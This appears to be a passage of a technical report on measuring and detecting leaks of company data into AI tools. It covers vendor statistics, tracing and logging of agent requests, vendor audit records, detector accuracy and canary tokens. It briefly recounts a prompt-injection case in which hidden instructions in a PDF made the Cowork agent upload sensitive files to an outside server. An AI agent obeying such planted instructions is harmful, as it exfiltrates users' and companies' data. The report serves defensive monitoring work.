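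The share of use on personal accounts depends heavily on the dataset. LayerX reports that 61.86% of ChatGPT conversations take place under personal identities, while Cyberhaven reports that 32.3% of ChatGPT use is on personal accounts. Their figures for Claude are close, at 61.09% and 58.2% respectively. The two companies have different customers and may count use differently, but neither publishes enough detail to explain the gap for ChatGPT.

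It is also unclear whether personal use is falling. LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025) put it at 67%, well above the 2026 figure of 47%, but variously described the 67% as a share of AI usage, of access to ChatGPT, and of employees.

### Heavy users and browser extensions

A small group of employees uses AI far more than the rest. In LayerX's data, the average user had 36 conversations, while each of the top 5% had at least 144, so the top 5% accounted for at least a fifth of all conversations. Akamai writes that a small group generates the majority of AI interactions, which may be true but does not follow from these numbers. It also says that heavy users are more likely to submit sensitive data, but gives no rate. Even if heavy users are no more careless than anyone else, they have more chances to make a mistake, so a security team with little time could reasonably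 start with them.

LayerX also examined browser extensions with AI features. About 73% of them ask for permissions that LayerX rates high or critical, and 42% can run their own code in web pages, compared with 15% of all extensions. About 10% of employees at companies with more than 2,500 staff have at least one AI extension, as do nearly 18% at companies with 1,000 to 2,500. The permissions show what an extension could do if its maker were dishonest or an attacker took it over, but an extension can need such access for legitimate reasons, as a translation extension does when it reads a page to translate it. LayerX does not say how many of the extensions actually copied conversations, as Urban VPN Proxy did.

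### How the numbers change in headlines

*77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns* (Underhill, October 2025) reports on LayerX's 2025 findings. But LayerX's 77% counts people who paste anything into AI tools, including text that is not secret.

The 77% figure also can't be a share of all employees, although LayerX writes "77% of employees" in some places and "77% of users" in others. In the same report, only 45% of employees use AI, and nobody can paste into an AI tool without using one. If 77% of those users paste something, that is about 35% of employees. LayerX adds that 22% of the people who paste include personal or payment card data, or about 8% of employees. At the invented firm, the headline would mean 1,540 people leaking secrets, but LayerX's figures imply that about 690 paste anything and about 150 paste personal or card data.

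The 8% figure leaves out source code, contracts and unpublished accounts, so the figure for leaks of all confidential data could be higher. Underhill's article also states that about 18% of employees paste data into AI tools, which contradicts its headline.

A second error appeared in June 2026, when *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) described a 93% rise as growth in sensitive data. The figure comes from the *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026), published in January by Zscaler, which inspects its customers' internet traffic. It measures growth in all data sent to AI applications in 2025, which totaled 18,033 terabytes. A press release checked with the writing assistant Grammarly therefore counts as much as a secret contract of the same length. Infosecurity Magazine, which published Palmer's article, had described the figure correctly in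 an earlier story, *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%*.

Zscaler counted 410 million policy violations involving ChatGPT, up 99.3%, using data from June to December 2025. These were attempts to send sensitive data that its software blocked, so they don't measure leaks. Zscaler (2026), in a press release covering about 9,000 organizations, also puts the growth in AI activity at 83% after correcting an earlier calculation. Most of the rise in violations could therefore come from people using AI more, without becoming any more careless.

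Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six-Month Update* (2026) can be misread in the same way. It reports that data movements into and out of AI web applications rose 80% over a year, but that figure includes downloads as well as uploads, and the report gives no new figure for the share of data that is sensitive.

The most recent headline figure comes from *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (McCague, 2026), which announced survey results for BlackFog, a company that sells software to prevent data theft. According to *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026), BlackFog commissioned the survey of 400 people who make IT security decisions at companies with more than 500 employees, half in the UK and half in the US. About 188 of them (47%) reported an exposure, and 77% of those said that a company-approved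 tool was involved. That is about 145 people, or 36% of everyone surveyed.

The survey's 77% figure counts companies that had at least one incident in an approved tool, so it would include a company with ten incidents, only one of them in an approved tool. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*, misreports it as 77% of incidents. The survey also doesn't show that approved tools are riskier than others, since companies can see far more of what happens in them.

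Many respondents were also poorly placed to answer, since only 48% could produce records showing what kinds of data had gone out through AI tools. Those without records who reported no exposure may simply not have noticed it.

### What an independent measurement would need

The sellers benefit from large numbers. LayerX advises security officers to start with the browser, which is where its product runs. Akamai's *Nearly Half of Enterprise AI Use Bypasses Corporate Security* quotes an executive who says older data loss prevention tools belong to an era of file transfers and emails. The sellers' customers are also not typical companies. Harmonic describes its own as "security-conscious", which might mean that their staff are more careful than average, or that the companies bought the product because they already had a problem.

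Still, few organizations other than the vendors hold comparable records. AI providers have the prompts but do not know what each customer considers confidential, and companies that log their own prompts rarely publish the results. The vendors also published most of the details that correct the headlines, including Cyberhaven's definition of "sensitive" and Harmonic's median of four employees. Their data is good evidence that staff regularly put sensitive material into AI tools and often use personal accounts, but poor evidence of the rate at any particular company.

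An independent study would start with companies chosen by size and industry, including some that have never bought monitoring products. The researchers would define "sensitive" in advance and report a customer's phone number separately from an unpublished contract. They would count prompts, conversations and employees over the same period, and record whether each account let the AI provider train on its data. Ideally they would begin before the companies introduced warnings or blocks, because these change what people type.

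Reviewers from each company would then have to read a random sample of prompts, including ones the detector had not flagged, to estimate how much it missed. This takes a lot of reading when sensitive prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is sensitive, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and chance could make that five or eighteen. Reviewers could read fewer prompts if they sampled a larger share of the flagged ones than of the rest and weighted the results to correct for it.

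Software on company devices would still miss personal phones, so the researchers would also have to ask employees. In one such survey, by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, 43% said they share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Such answers can cover phone use, but they depend on people's honesty and on what each person considers sensitive. Researchers could check the answers by asking the same questions of employees whose prompts they had also reviewed.

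## What should be logged, and how?

A company should record metadata for every request to its LLM applications, including tool calls and approvals. It should keep the text of prompts and replies in a separate store that few people can open. The company can set this up itself for applications it builds, but for those it buys, it depends on the vendor's records, which may omit some products, older app versions, or cloud sessions.

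### The trace of one request

Suppose a salesperson at the invented firm asks an agent to summarize a customer's contract and save the summary in the customer database. The firm built this agent, so it decides what to record. The agent finds the contract, drafts the summary, waits for the salesperson to approve the change to the database, saves the summary and tells her it has finished. The trace might look like this:

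| Span | Duration | Main fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agent run | 39.0 s | User: employee 1182; agent: contract-assistant, version 3.2; conversation: 7741 |
| 2. Model call | 1.2 s | Model requested: model-a; model that answered: model-a-2026-10-14; tokens: 900 in, 40 out; finish reason: tool call |
| 3. Retrieval | 0.3 s | Source: contracts folder; document: contract 5519, version 4; relevance score: 0.93 |
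| 4. Model call | 6.5 s | Same models; tokens: 15,400 in, 450 out; finish reason: tool call |
| 5. Approval | 28.0 s | Tool: save_summary; decision: approved; decided by: employee 1182 |
| 6. Tool call, agent's side | 0.6 s | Tool: save_summary; result: success |
| 7. Tool call, database's side | 0.4 s | Record changed: customer 208; result: success |
| 8. Model call | 2.4 s | Same models; tokens: 15,900 in, 60 out; finish reason: stop |

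Each span has the trace's identifier, its own identifier, and the identifier of the span that contains it. Monitoring software uses these identifiers to draw the trace as a tree. Here the agent run contains all the other steps, and the agent's side of the tool call contains the database's side.

The trace has separate fields for the model requested and the model used because providers often accept a general name and run a dated version. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by the database vendor Greptime, gives the example of a request for gpt-4o handled by gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If the firm's summaries get worse on a day when its developers changed nothing, the second field shows whether the provider switched versions.

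The finish reason records why the model stopped, such as completing its reply, asking for a tool, or reaching the length limit. In the incident Munaf described, replies broke off because the processors' memory was filling up. A rising share of replies ending at the length limit would have pointed engineers towards the cause.

The token counts show what the agent used its tokens on. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the application resends the conversation each time. The contract is about 14,400 tokens long and goes to the model twice, which accounts for 28,800 of the 32,200 input tokens.

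The approval took 28 of the 39 seconds, so without that span the agent would look slow. The span should also record who decided and what that person saw, because an approval is weak evidence if the screen showed only a button. It could include a hash of the proposed change, a short code computed from the text, which will differ if the text is changed. An investigator can then compare hashes to check that the agent saved the same summary the salesperson approved.

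The log should also distinguish a person's approval from an automatic one. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, records whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or existing permissions let it run, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

A gateway alone could not produce this trace. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that a gateway records the model traffic that passes through it but not retrieval, planning or tool use inside the application. At the invented firm, it would record the three model calls, including the model's request to save a summary, but not that the salesperson approved the change or that the database accepted it. Wang's article is on the website of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, so its account of a gateway's limits is somewhat more credible.

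### Shared names for the fields

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and fields. Without them, one team may call a field "prompt_tokens" and another "tokens_in", which makes it hard to search both applications at once.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and tools. A model span must include the operation and the provider, and should include the token counts, the finish reason and the model that generated the response. A retrieval span can list each document's identifier and relevance score. A tool span should include the tool's name and, where available, the call's identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for the whole agent run, with fields for the agent's name, identifier and version.

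The conventions' fields for model calls and tools do not include the user or a person's approval. This is a serious gap for security work, since an investigator will usually want to know first who made a request and who allowed it. The firm has to add both, and should use the same names for them across all its teams. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, would fill part of the gap by recording in the trace which permission rule applied to a tool call and whether it led to a denial.

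The conventions are also unfinished. In April 2024, OpenTelemetry formed a group to write them, and every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, according to Greptime. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions, released in June 2026, moved everything on generative AI to a dedicated repository. Wang checked the new repository on August 21 and found that it was still labeled "Development" and had no official release. Work was continuing in November, when OpenTelemetry (2026) published a post on adding the conventions to more agent frameworks. The old pages remain online with a notice that they are no longer maintained, and a developer who finds one through a search engine may copy outdated names.

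Renaming a field can silently disable an alert. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that uses the old field to detect calls to unapproved providers will stop matching once developers update their software. The dashboard will then show no unapproved calls, whether or not staff are making them. Another of OpenTelemetry's November posts warns about this ambiguity in empty dashboards.

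The firm should still use the conventions, because inventing its own names would leave it with even more translation work later. But it should pin the version it uses and test each update before adopting it. It can also send one known request through every application each day and raise an alarm if the expected trace does not arrive.

### Keeping a trace whole across MCP

Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests between agents and tools. The tool sits behind an MCP server, a program that may run on another machine or belong to another company. The agent and the server each record their own work. Unless they share an identifier, they produce two unconnected traces, one of the agent's request and one of the resulting action, such as a database change.

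The Model Context Protocol project has settled how to connect them. The agent's software puts the identifiers in a part of the request called `_meta`, under the name `traceparent`. At the invented firm this works as follows:

1. The agent's software opens span 6 and gives it an identifier.
2. It writes the trace's identifier and span 6's identifier into `traceparent` and sends the request to the MCP server.
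3. The server reads the value and opens span 7 in the same trace, with span 6 as its parent.
4. Both programs send their spans to the firm's monitoring system, which joins them.

Web services normally pass these identifiers in the header of a web request. MCP can also connect two programs on one computer without a web request, so the identifiers have to travel in the message itself. The project wrote the rule down because developers might otherwise have chosen different names for the same value and broken the link.

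The method works only if both programs support it. Google Cloud's *Investigate MCP calls using Trace* states that some of its remote MCP servers can write a span when they receive a tool call, so a customer cannot assume that all of them do. If an outside company runs the server, the server's spans may go only to that company's monitoring system. The firm then sees that its agent sent a request and got a reply, but has to ask the supplier what happened in between, which is much easier for the supplier to answer if they share a trace identifier.

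The same part of the message can carry extra values under the name `baggage`. A developer might use it to send the employee's name or the customer's account number. This is convenient inside the firm, but it discloses the data if the server belongs to someone else.

### Where to keep the text

The trace above contains no text from the contract, the summary or the conversation. OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for such content:

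- **Record none.** This is the default.
- **Put the text on the spans.** OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are met, for example in a test system.
- **Store the text separately and put a reference to it on the span.** OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

Storing the text on the spans is most convenient for developers, who can see a prompt next to the error it caused. But Greptime points out that everyone with access to the traces can then read it. At the invented firm, an engineer investigating a slow database could read the contract. Long texts may also exceed the monitoring system's size limits.

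Separate storage avoids both problems. Engineers can work with the spans, while only a few investigators can open the text, and the system can log each time they do. The firm can also delete the text after a few weeks and keep the spans for longer. But OpenTelemetry has not yet set a common way to write the reference from a span to its text, so the firm needs to choose one format and check that its monitoring tools can follow it.

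The firm's 100,000 daily prompts, at 20 kilobytes each, come to about 2 gigabytes of text a day, or 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Twenty kilobytes is roughly 3,000 words, enough for retrieved passages as well as what the employee typed. If each prompt also produces three spans of about one kilobyte each, the metadata adds 0.3 gigabytes a day.

Agents can raise the total considerably, because each model call includes everything that came before it. If an agent makes *n* calls and each adds *s* kilobytes, storing the full input every time takes *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes. Ten calls that each add 20 kilobytes would take 1,100 kilobytes, compared with 200 if the system stores each new piece once. If 5,000 of the firm's daily prompts started such a task, storing the full inputs would take 5.5 gigabytes a day, nearly three times as much as the other 95,000 prompts together.

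Even then, the firm can afford the storage. A better reason to store less text is that it attracts intruders and contains secrets, as the thefts of stored chats and agent traces at Notion and Cursor showed. The firm could remove passwords and keys before it stores anything, though Cursor's attempt missed some. It could also store only a hash of most prompts. Kube Agentic Networking suggests referring to prompts by hash to avoid logging their full text. A hash shows whether two prompts were identical, but an investigator cannot read the prompt from it.

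### The records that vendors provide

The firm cannot add spans to an assistant that a vendor runs, so it has to work with what the vendor records. Vendors offer three main kinds of record:

- An **audit log** lists logins and administrators' actions, such as creating a key or changing a setting.
- A **compliance interface** lets authorized software fetch transcripts of what users and the model wrote. The vendor holds the transcripts, and the company asks for them when it needs them.
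- An **event stream** sends a short record of each action to the company's own servers while the work is going on.

If a purchased agent emails a contract to the wrong address, the event stream could set off an alert within minutes. The transcript would show what the agent had read and why it chose that address, and the audit log would show which administrator had given the agent access to email. A company with only one of these records would lack some of this information.

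Vendors do not always separate the three. Anthropic's Compliance API, its interface for fetching transcripts, now also returns audit log events. So a buyer has to check which products and sessions each record covers rather than rely on the record's name.

### The Claude Cowork logging gap

Claude Cowork can read and change files on an employee's computer, run commands and browse the web. When companies began to use it, they had no central record of what it did. MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (March 26, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Cowork activity was "not captured in Audit Logs, Compliance API, or Data Exports". This applied even to Enterprise customers, whose ordinary Claude chats were captured. Cowork kept the conversation history on each employee's computer. Anthropic told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work.

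MintMCP sells a gateway that records some of this activity, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but Anthropic's own statement confirms the gap. Soon after Cowork's launch, PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions in a PDF could make Cowork upload sensitive files to an outside server. A company hit by such an attack would have had no audit record of which files Cowork had opened.

Anthropic did offer an event stream at the time, but stated that it did not replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

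**Transcripts.** Anthropic later extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code, in beta and for Enterprise customers only. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists sessions that leave no transcript in the API, including Claude Code on the web and Claude sessions that run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Anthropic records a session on an employee's computer as its requests reach Anthropic's servers. The transcript therefore shows what the user asked, what the model wrote, and the tool calls and results, but not what happened on the computer. If Cowork runs a script that copies files to another folder, an investigator can read the command but can see its effects only if the script reported them. The transcript also leaves out images, PDFs, the standing instructions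 and the model's reasoning.

By default, the interface cuts off each tool input and each text entry in a tool result after 10,000 bytes. The contract in the example is about 58,000 bytes long, so an investigator would see only the first sixth of it. The missing part might contain the hidden instruction that caused the leak. The investigator can request up to about one million bytes, but has to know that this option exists.

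Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years unless the customer has set a different period. According to Anthropic's training material, it captures them only while the Compliance API is switched on. A company that switches on the API after an incident will not find transcripts of sessions that had already ended.

A company that regularly copies transcripts can also miss some because new activity takes a few minutes to appear in the interface. If each run of the copying program retrieves only sessions updated since the exact time of the previous run, it can permanently miss a session whose last activity had not yet appeared by then. Anthropic advises starting the period covered by each search a few minutes before the previous run and removing the duplicates.

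Cowork can also send events to the company's own servers in OpenTelemetry's format. Anthropic's technical reference lists events for prompts, replies, requests to the model, errors, tool results and permission decisions. All the events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so a security team can list everything Cowork did in response. Cowork sends no events until an administrator enters the address of the receiving server.

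Whether the events contain text depends on the app's version and on a policy the company installs on each computer. Current versions send only metadata unless the policy enables more. Some older versions send prompts, replies and tool inputs if the policy is unset. To turn text off on every version that supports the policy, an administrator has to enter an empty list (`[]`). If the value is left blank, the app treats the policy as unset, so an older version could keep sending full text.

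The policy does not cover Cowork sessions that employees start on the web or a phone, or scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. These send only metadata, so the company needs the Compliance API to see any of their text.

The event stream carries token counts, costs and folder paths, which the transcripts lack. For Cowork's tool results, it gives details such as size and success, but only the transcripts include the content. By default, the employee's computer sends the event stream over its own network connection, so a fault or a blocked connection there can leave a gap in the company's records. Anthropic records the transcripts on its own servers, which makes them better evidence in a dispute.

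### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI holds the records in its Compliance Platform and customers fetch copies, as with Anthropic's Compliance API. A copying tool such as Fivetran's can fetch records going back only a limited time, and a leak may take months to discover, so a company that relies on such a tool must start copying before anything goes wrong.

Microsoft's audit records for Copilot list the files behind each reply. If the invented firm learns that someone has leaked its unpublished accounts, it can search these records for every Copilot session that opened them, and it doesn't have to read any conversations. With Cowork, an investigator would have to look for the file in each transcript's tool calls or in the event stream.

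Companies that use several vendors can collect some of these records in one place. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of security products that read Claude data, including Microsoft Purview, compliance software that also covers Copilot. The Purview entry mentions Claude's activity feed and chats but not Cowork sessions, so a buyer should test whether Purview receives those too.

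### A minimum log for three purposes

What a company needs to keep depends on what it wants to find out. The table gives a reasonable minimum for three common purposes.

| Purpose | Minimum metadata | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging | Trace and span identifiers, times, errors, model requested, model that answered, application version, tokens, finish reason, documents retrieved, tools called | Failed requests and a small sample of the rest, kept briefly |
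| Investigating a leak | User, account and device, files opened with their version and label, tools called, destination of anything sent out, decisions by guardrails | Prompts, replies, tool inputs and tool results, in restricted storage |
| Proving compliance | Logins, changes to permissions and settings, approvals and refusals with the name of the person, the policy in force at the time, gaps in logging | Often none, unless a rule requires the company to keep the communication itself |

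Debugging needs the least logged text because important faults usually recur, and developers can often reproduce them with invented data. However, developers need a record of which versions of the application and its system prompt were running, so they can tell whether a change in quality followed a change they made.

Investigating a leak requires logging the most text, because the investigator cannot know in advance which request will matter. The destination field is the most valuable for this purpose and the easiest to forget. A span that records only that the agent called the email tool does not show who received the message. File versions matter too, because an employee may edit or delete a document between the leak and the investigation.

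For proving compliance, it matters more that records are trustworthy than that they are extensive. An auditor will want to know that nobody could have altered them, so the company should send them to a system where neither the agent nor the people under review can change or delete them. The company should also record when logging was off, because three months without a refused action could mean either that the guardrail had nothing to refuse or that it had stopped reporting.

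These are technical minimums. Data protection law may limit how long the company can keep such records and who can read them.

### What metadata alone can reveal

Metadata is enough to find many problems. Suppose an employee at the invented firm usually sends prompts of about 500 tokens. One evening, the employee's account sends 90,000 tokens to a model the firm has never used. The security team can see the change without reading the prompt. It can also see an agent calling the same tool 400 times, an application whose cost has doubled, or an agent that opened a web page and then sent an email to a new address.

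But the team cannot tell whether the 90,000 tokens were the customer database or a public manual. It has to ask the employee, find a copy of the text or check which files were open at the time.

Small leaks are even harder to see, because a password may be only ten tokens long and pasting one into a prompt barely changes the token count. It is also hard to tell from metadata whether a reply was right. If the agent saves another customer's terms in the summary, the trace may differ from the one in the table only in the document's identifier. If the agent finds the right contract but misreads it, every field in the trace could be the same.

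Metadata can also be confidential. A folder name like "Planned layoffs, Lyon office" gives away its contents, and a list of the files an employee opened may reveal an illness or a complaint against a manager. Cowork's events always include the paths of the folders an employee has connected, even when the company has turned off text in the events. They also include error messages, which Anthropic warns can repeat part of the request that caused them. The company should filter these fields before the events reach its monitoring system and restrict access to the metadata too.

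## How can leaks be detected?

A company can scan text on its way to an AI tool, or it can plant fake secrets and wait for someone to use them. Scanning can stop a leak, but it works only where the company can read the text, and it raises many false alarms. Planted secrets rarely raise false alarms and can reveal a theft inside a supplier's systems, but only after the data has been taken.

### Methods of recognizing confidential text

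Suppose an accountant at the fictional firm writes a prompt containing a customer's name and card number, a paragraph copied from a contract, and the sentence "We close the Lyon office in March." The usual detection methods find different parts of this prompt.

A pattern describes the shape of a piece of text, such as the sixteen digits of most payment cards. When text matches, the software can apply a checksum, a calculation that shows whether the last digit fits the others. A random string of digits passes only one time in ten. Patterns are fast and work well for anything with a fixed form. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that its rules achieved F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 100% for email addresses and 95.5% for bank cards. But many identifiers look like any other code. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a dataset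 that labels "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that doesn't mention a passport. Many tools therefore also look for nearby words such as "passport". Patterns would find the accountant's card number but not the sentence about Lyon.

Exact matching compares prompts with the company's own data. The company exports its customer list, and the software hashes each name and account number, then looks for text in prompts that has the same hash. This flags only names that are on the list. A customer called Martin would still cause false alarms when a prompt mentions another Martin, so the company could require a match on two fields from the same row, such as a name and an account number. Exact matching misses misspellings, nicknames and customers who joined after the last export.

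Document fingerprints find copied passages. The software hashes every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a protected document and looks for those hashes in prompts. A 1,000-word contract has 993 such runs, and changing one word breaks at most eight of them, so a copied paragraph would still match after light editing. Changing every eighth word breaks all of them, as does summarizing or translating the text. The firm also has to fingerprint a document before anyone leaks it, so this method would miss a draft written the same morning.

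A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples, so it can use the surrounding words to tell a phone number from an order number. Hsu and Berlin at Cisco trained one on 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. A classifier finds only the categories it has learned, and theirs covers twelve, including card, passport and bank account numbers, but not names or business plans.

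A large language model can check a prompt against a written description of what the company considers confidential. It is the only one of these methods with a good chance of catching the sentence about Lyon, and it may also identify the contract as a public template. But it is slower and costs more, and it can't determine whether the firm has already announced the closure without being given that information. Instructions hidden in the text might also change its result. The firm would also be sending its confidential text to one more model, and possibly to one more supplier.

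Companies can combine these methods to save money. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses patterns to find possible passwords and keys, then a language model to identify the real ones. Hsu and Berlin propose a similar order for personal data, in which their small classifier scans all traffic and more expensive checks run only on what it flags.

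### How accurate are the detectors?

Published results for the same detector vary too much for any single figure to be a reliable guide. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Microsoft Presidio, a free tool that combines patterns with software for recognizing names, found about 75% of the personal data. It found only 13% in *PIIBench* (2026), which combines several public datasets. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) compares trained detectors on legal and medical texts.

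| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* | Presidio (Large) | 25% | 75% |
| *PIIBench* | Presidio | 15% | 13% |
| *PIIBench* | XtremeDistil FiNER | 70% | 2% |
| *GLiNER2-PII* | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 25–27% | 64–67% |
| *GLiNER2-PII* | gliner_multi_pii-v1 | 48–52% | 31% |

Part of the variation comes from the scoring. PIIBench gives credit only if the detector marks exactly the right characters and names the right type of data. A detector that flags a phone number as an account number fails this test, but it would still alert the security team. Presidio has a rule for card numbers but found none of the 23 in PIIBench, possibly because invented card numbers often fail the checksum.

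Measured performance also depends on how the test data is labelled. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a widely used dataset under stricter definitions and dropped many of the original labels. In five categories, including card and passport numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples marked positive by either set of labels were positive only in the original. Two language models reviewed a sample of these disagreements and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time, so many cases remained debatable. The Cisco classifier had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under its makers' new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones.

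Language models are the best detectors of highly sensitive data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the highly sensitive items, which include health data, criminal offences and dates of birth, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. For partial mentions, such as the last four digits of a social security number, Presidio found 2%, GPT-4.1 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 84%. Newer models would probably find more.

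Language models can also raise far fewer false alarms. In the tutoring test, Presidio raised about 220 false alarms for every 75 real items it found. The best language models cut false alarms by as much as 90% with similar recall. A 90% cut would leave about 22 false alarms and raise precision from 25% to about 77%.

All these tests count individual items, whereas a security team mostly cares about whole prompts. If a detector finds 31% of names and its misses are independent, it has about a 98% chance of finding at least one name in a prompt that contains ten. A detector with poor recall can therefore be quite good at detecting pasted customer lists and still miss most prompts that contain a single name.

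Detectors for passwords and keys are harder to compare because researchers can't publish the real credentials they test on. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) uses 194 real credentials from 113 enterprise applications. *SecretSifter* (2026) tests a tool for finding credentials in live web traffic, using data from a single organization. The tool's author, who acknowledges that the recall figures may not hold elsewhere, already knew which kinds of credential that organization used and gave some competing tools only six extra rules.

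*Argus* (2025) tests whether detectors can recognize false secrets, which are strings that look like passwords but are not. It uses only 20 of them, so even a detector that got all 20 right could have an error rate as high as 14%.

The firm would learn more by running two or three detectors on a few thousand of its own prompts and having someone read a sample of what each flagged and missed.

### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

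If 1% of the firm's 100,000 daily prompts contain confidential data, rather than the 0.1% assumed in the earlier example, a detector with 90% recall finds 900 of those 1,000 prompts. Any of the other 99,000 that it flags are false alarms.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, the first detector creates 195 hours of work a day, enough for about 24 people, while the second creates about 47 hours, enough for six. The firm usually can't match the second detector by making the first less sensitive, because recall would also fall.

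A second check can remove many of the false alarms before they reach reviewers. Suppose a language model checks the 5,850 prompts that the first detector flagged, and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 855 true and 495 false alarms, so precision rises to about 63%, and the language model has processed fewer than 6% of the day's prompts. In practice it may keep more than 10% of the false alarms, since prompts that the first detector wrongly flagged are likely to be harder than average to classify.

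Precision on a benchmark is a poor predictor of precision at the firm, because benchmarks contain far more personal data than ordinary prompts. The REDACT records average 24 items of personal data each. To account for this, Hsu and Berlin set every detector's threshold on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so that they compared recall at a similar, low rate of false alarms. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same measurement.

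### Facts spread over many prompts

Even an accurate detector can miss a leak if it checks each prompt separately. Suppose that, over a week, a manager asks an assistant how much notice French law requires for dismissing 120 people, who sublets office space in Lyon, and how companies usually announce a site closure, then asks it to reword an invitation to a board meeting in March. Thousands of people might make any one of these requests, but anyone who saw all four could guess that the company plans to close its Lyon office and dismiss 120 people.

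When no single prompt contains the confidential fact, patterns and fingerprints have nothing to match. This is an extreme case of the weakness that Akamai sees in traditional DLP. A language model does no better if it is given only one question.

The firm could check whole conversations, but this helps only if the manager asked all four questions in the same one. Checking everything an employee writes in a week would mean reading about 250 prompts, or 750,000 words if each prompt has the 3,000 words assumed earlier. The software could instead keep a short running list of the subjects each person raises, but the list would itself be confidential. It would also raise more false alarms, because an employment lawyer asks about dismissals every week. And if the manager asked two of the questions on a personal phone, the firm would see only the other two.

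### Where to watch

A detector can only check text that passes through it. Companies can put detectors in five main places, none of which covers employees' personal phones.

A browser extension or managed browser reads what employees type or paste before it is encrypted, whichever account they use, and can warn them before they send it. It also covers little-known tools, which matters because AI use is spread across many applications. In the LayerX data that Akamai published, more than 20% of an organization used each of the top four AI applications on average, but fewer than 5% used each application after the tenth. Browser monitoring misses desktop programs and agents that run outside the browser.

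Software on a company laptop can monitor files, the clipboard and running programs. The laptop is the best place to catch a coding agent reading a password file, although the software may not show why the agent read it. The software can't monitor an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud.

**Network.** A company can route traffic through a server that decrypts it, scans it and encrypts it again. Each employee's laptop has to trust the company's certificate, and some applications refuse such connections. An employee can avoid the scan by connecting the laptop to a phone's hotspot, unless the laptop sends all its traffic through the server.

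The **gateway** receives the full prompt, including any retrieved documents added to what the employee typed, but only from applications the company has connected to it.

A company fetches vendor transcripts after the conversation, so they can't prevent a leak. But they may be the company's only record of what an agent did on the vendor's servers.

| Place | Sees personal accounts? | Sees agents? | Can stop a leak? |
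| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | Yes, in a managed browser | Only those working in that browser | Yes, before the employee sends the prompt |
| Device | Yes, on a managed laptop | Those running on the laptop | Yes, by blocking an upload or a program |
| Network | Yes, where it can decrypt the traffic | Those whose traffic crosses the company's network | Yes, if it holds the traffic until the scan ends |
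| Gateway | No | Model calls by connected agents | Yes, before the text reaches the model |
| Vendor transcripts | No | The vendor's own agents, with gaps | No |

A company whose staff mostly paste text into chat assistants should probably start by monitoring the browser. A company that runs coding agents also needs monitoring software on the device, or it will miss much of what the agents do.

### Canary tokens and the Dragos experiment

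Canary tokens can show what happens to a prompt inside a supplier's systems, which none of these places can. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the industrial security company Dragos planted secrets that revealed three unnoticed breaches. Dragos's own report of November 19, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), adds that some providers ignored customers' privacy settings.

Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each carried its own fake secrets, such as web links, passwords or keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains the method, which for an AWS key works like this:

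1. Dragos creates a real key to an empty AWS account and turns on full logging.
2. It puts the key in a single prompt and records the model, the route and the privacy setting.
3. If anyone tries the key, the log shows when, from which address and what they tried to do.
4. Dragos looks up which prompt contained the key.

Dragos also traced the path of its requests. Each request included a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Slightly broken requests produced error messages that exposed the chain of companies handling the requests. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

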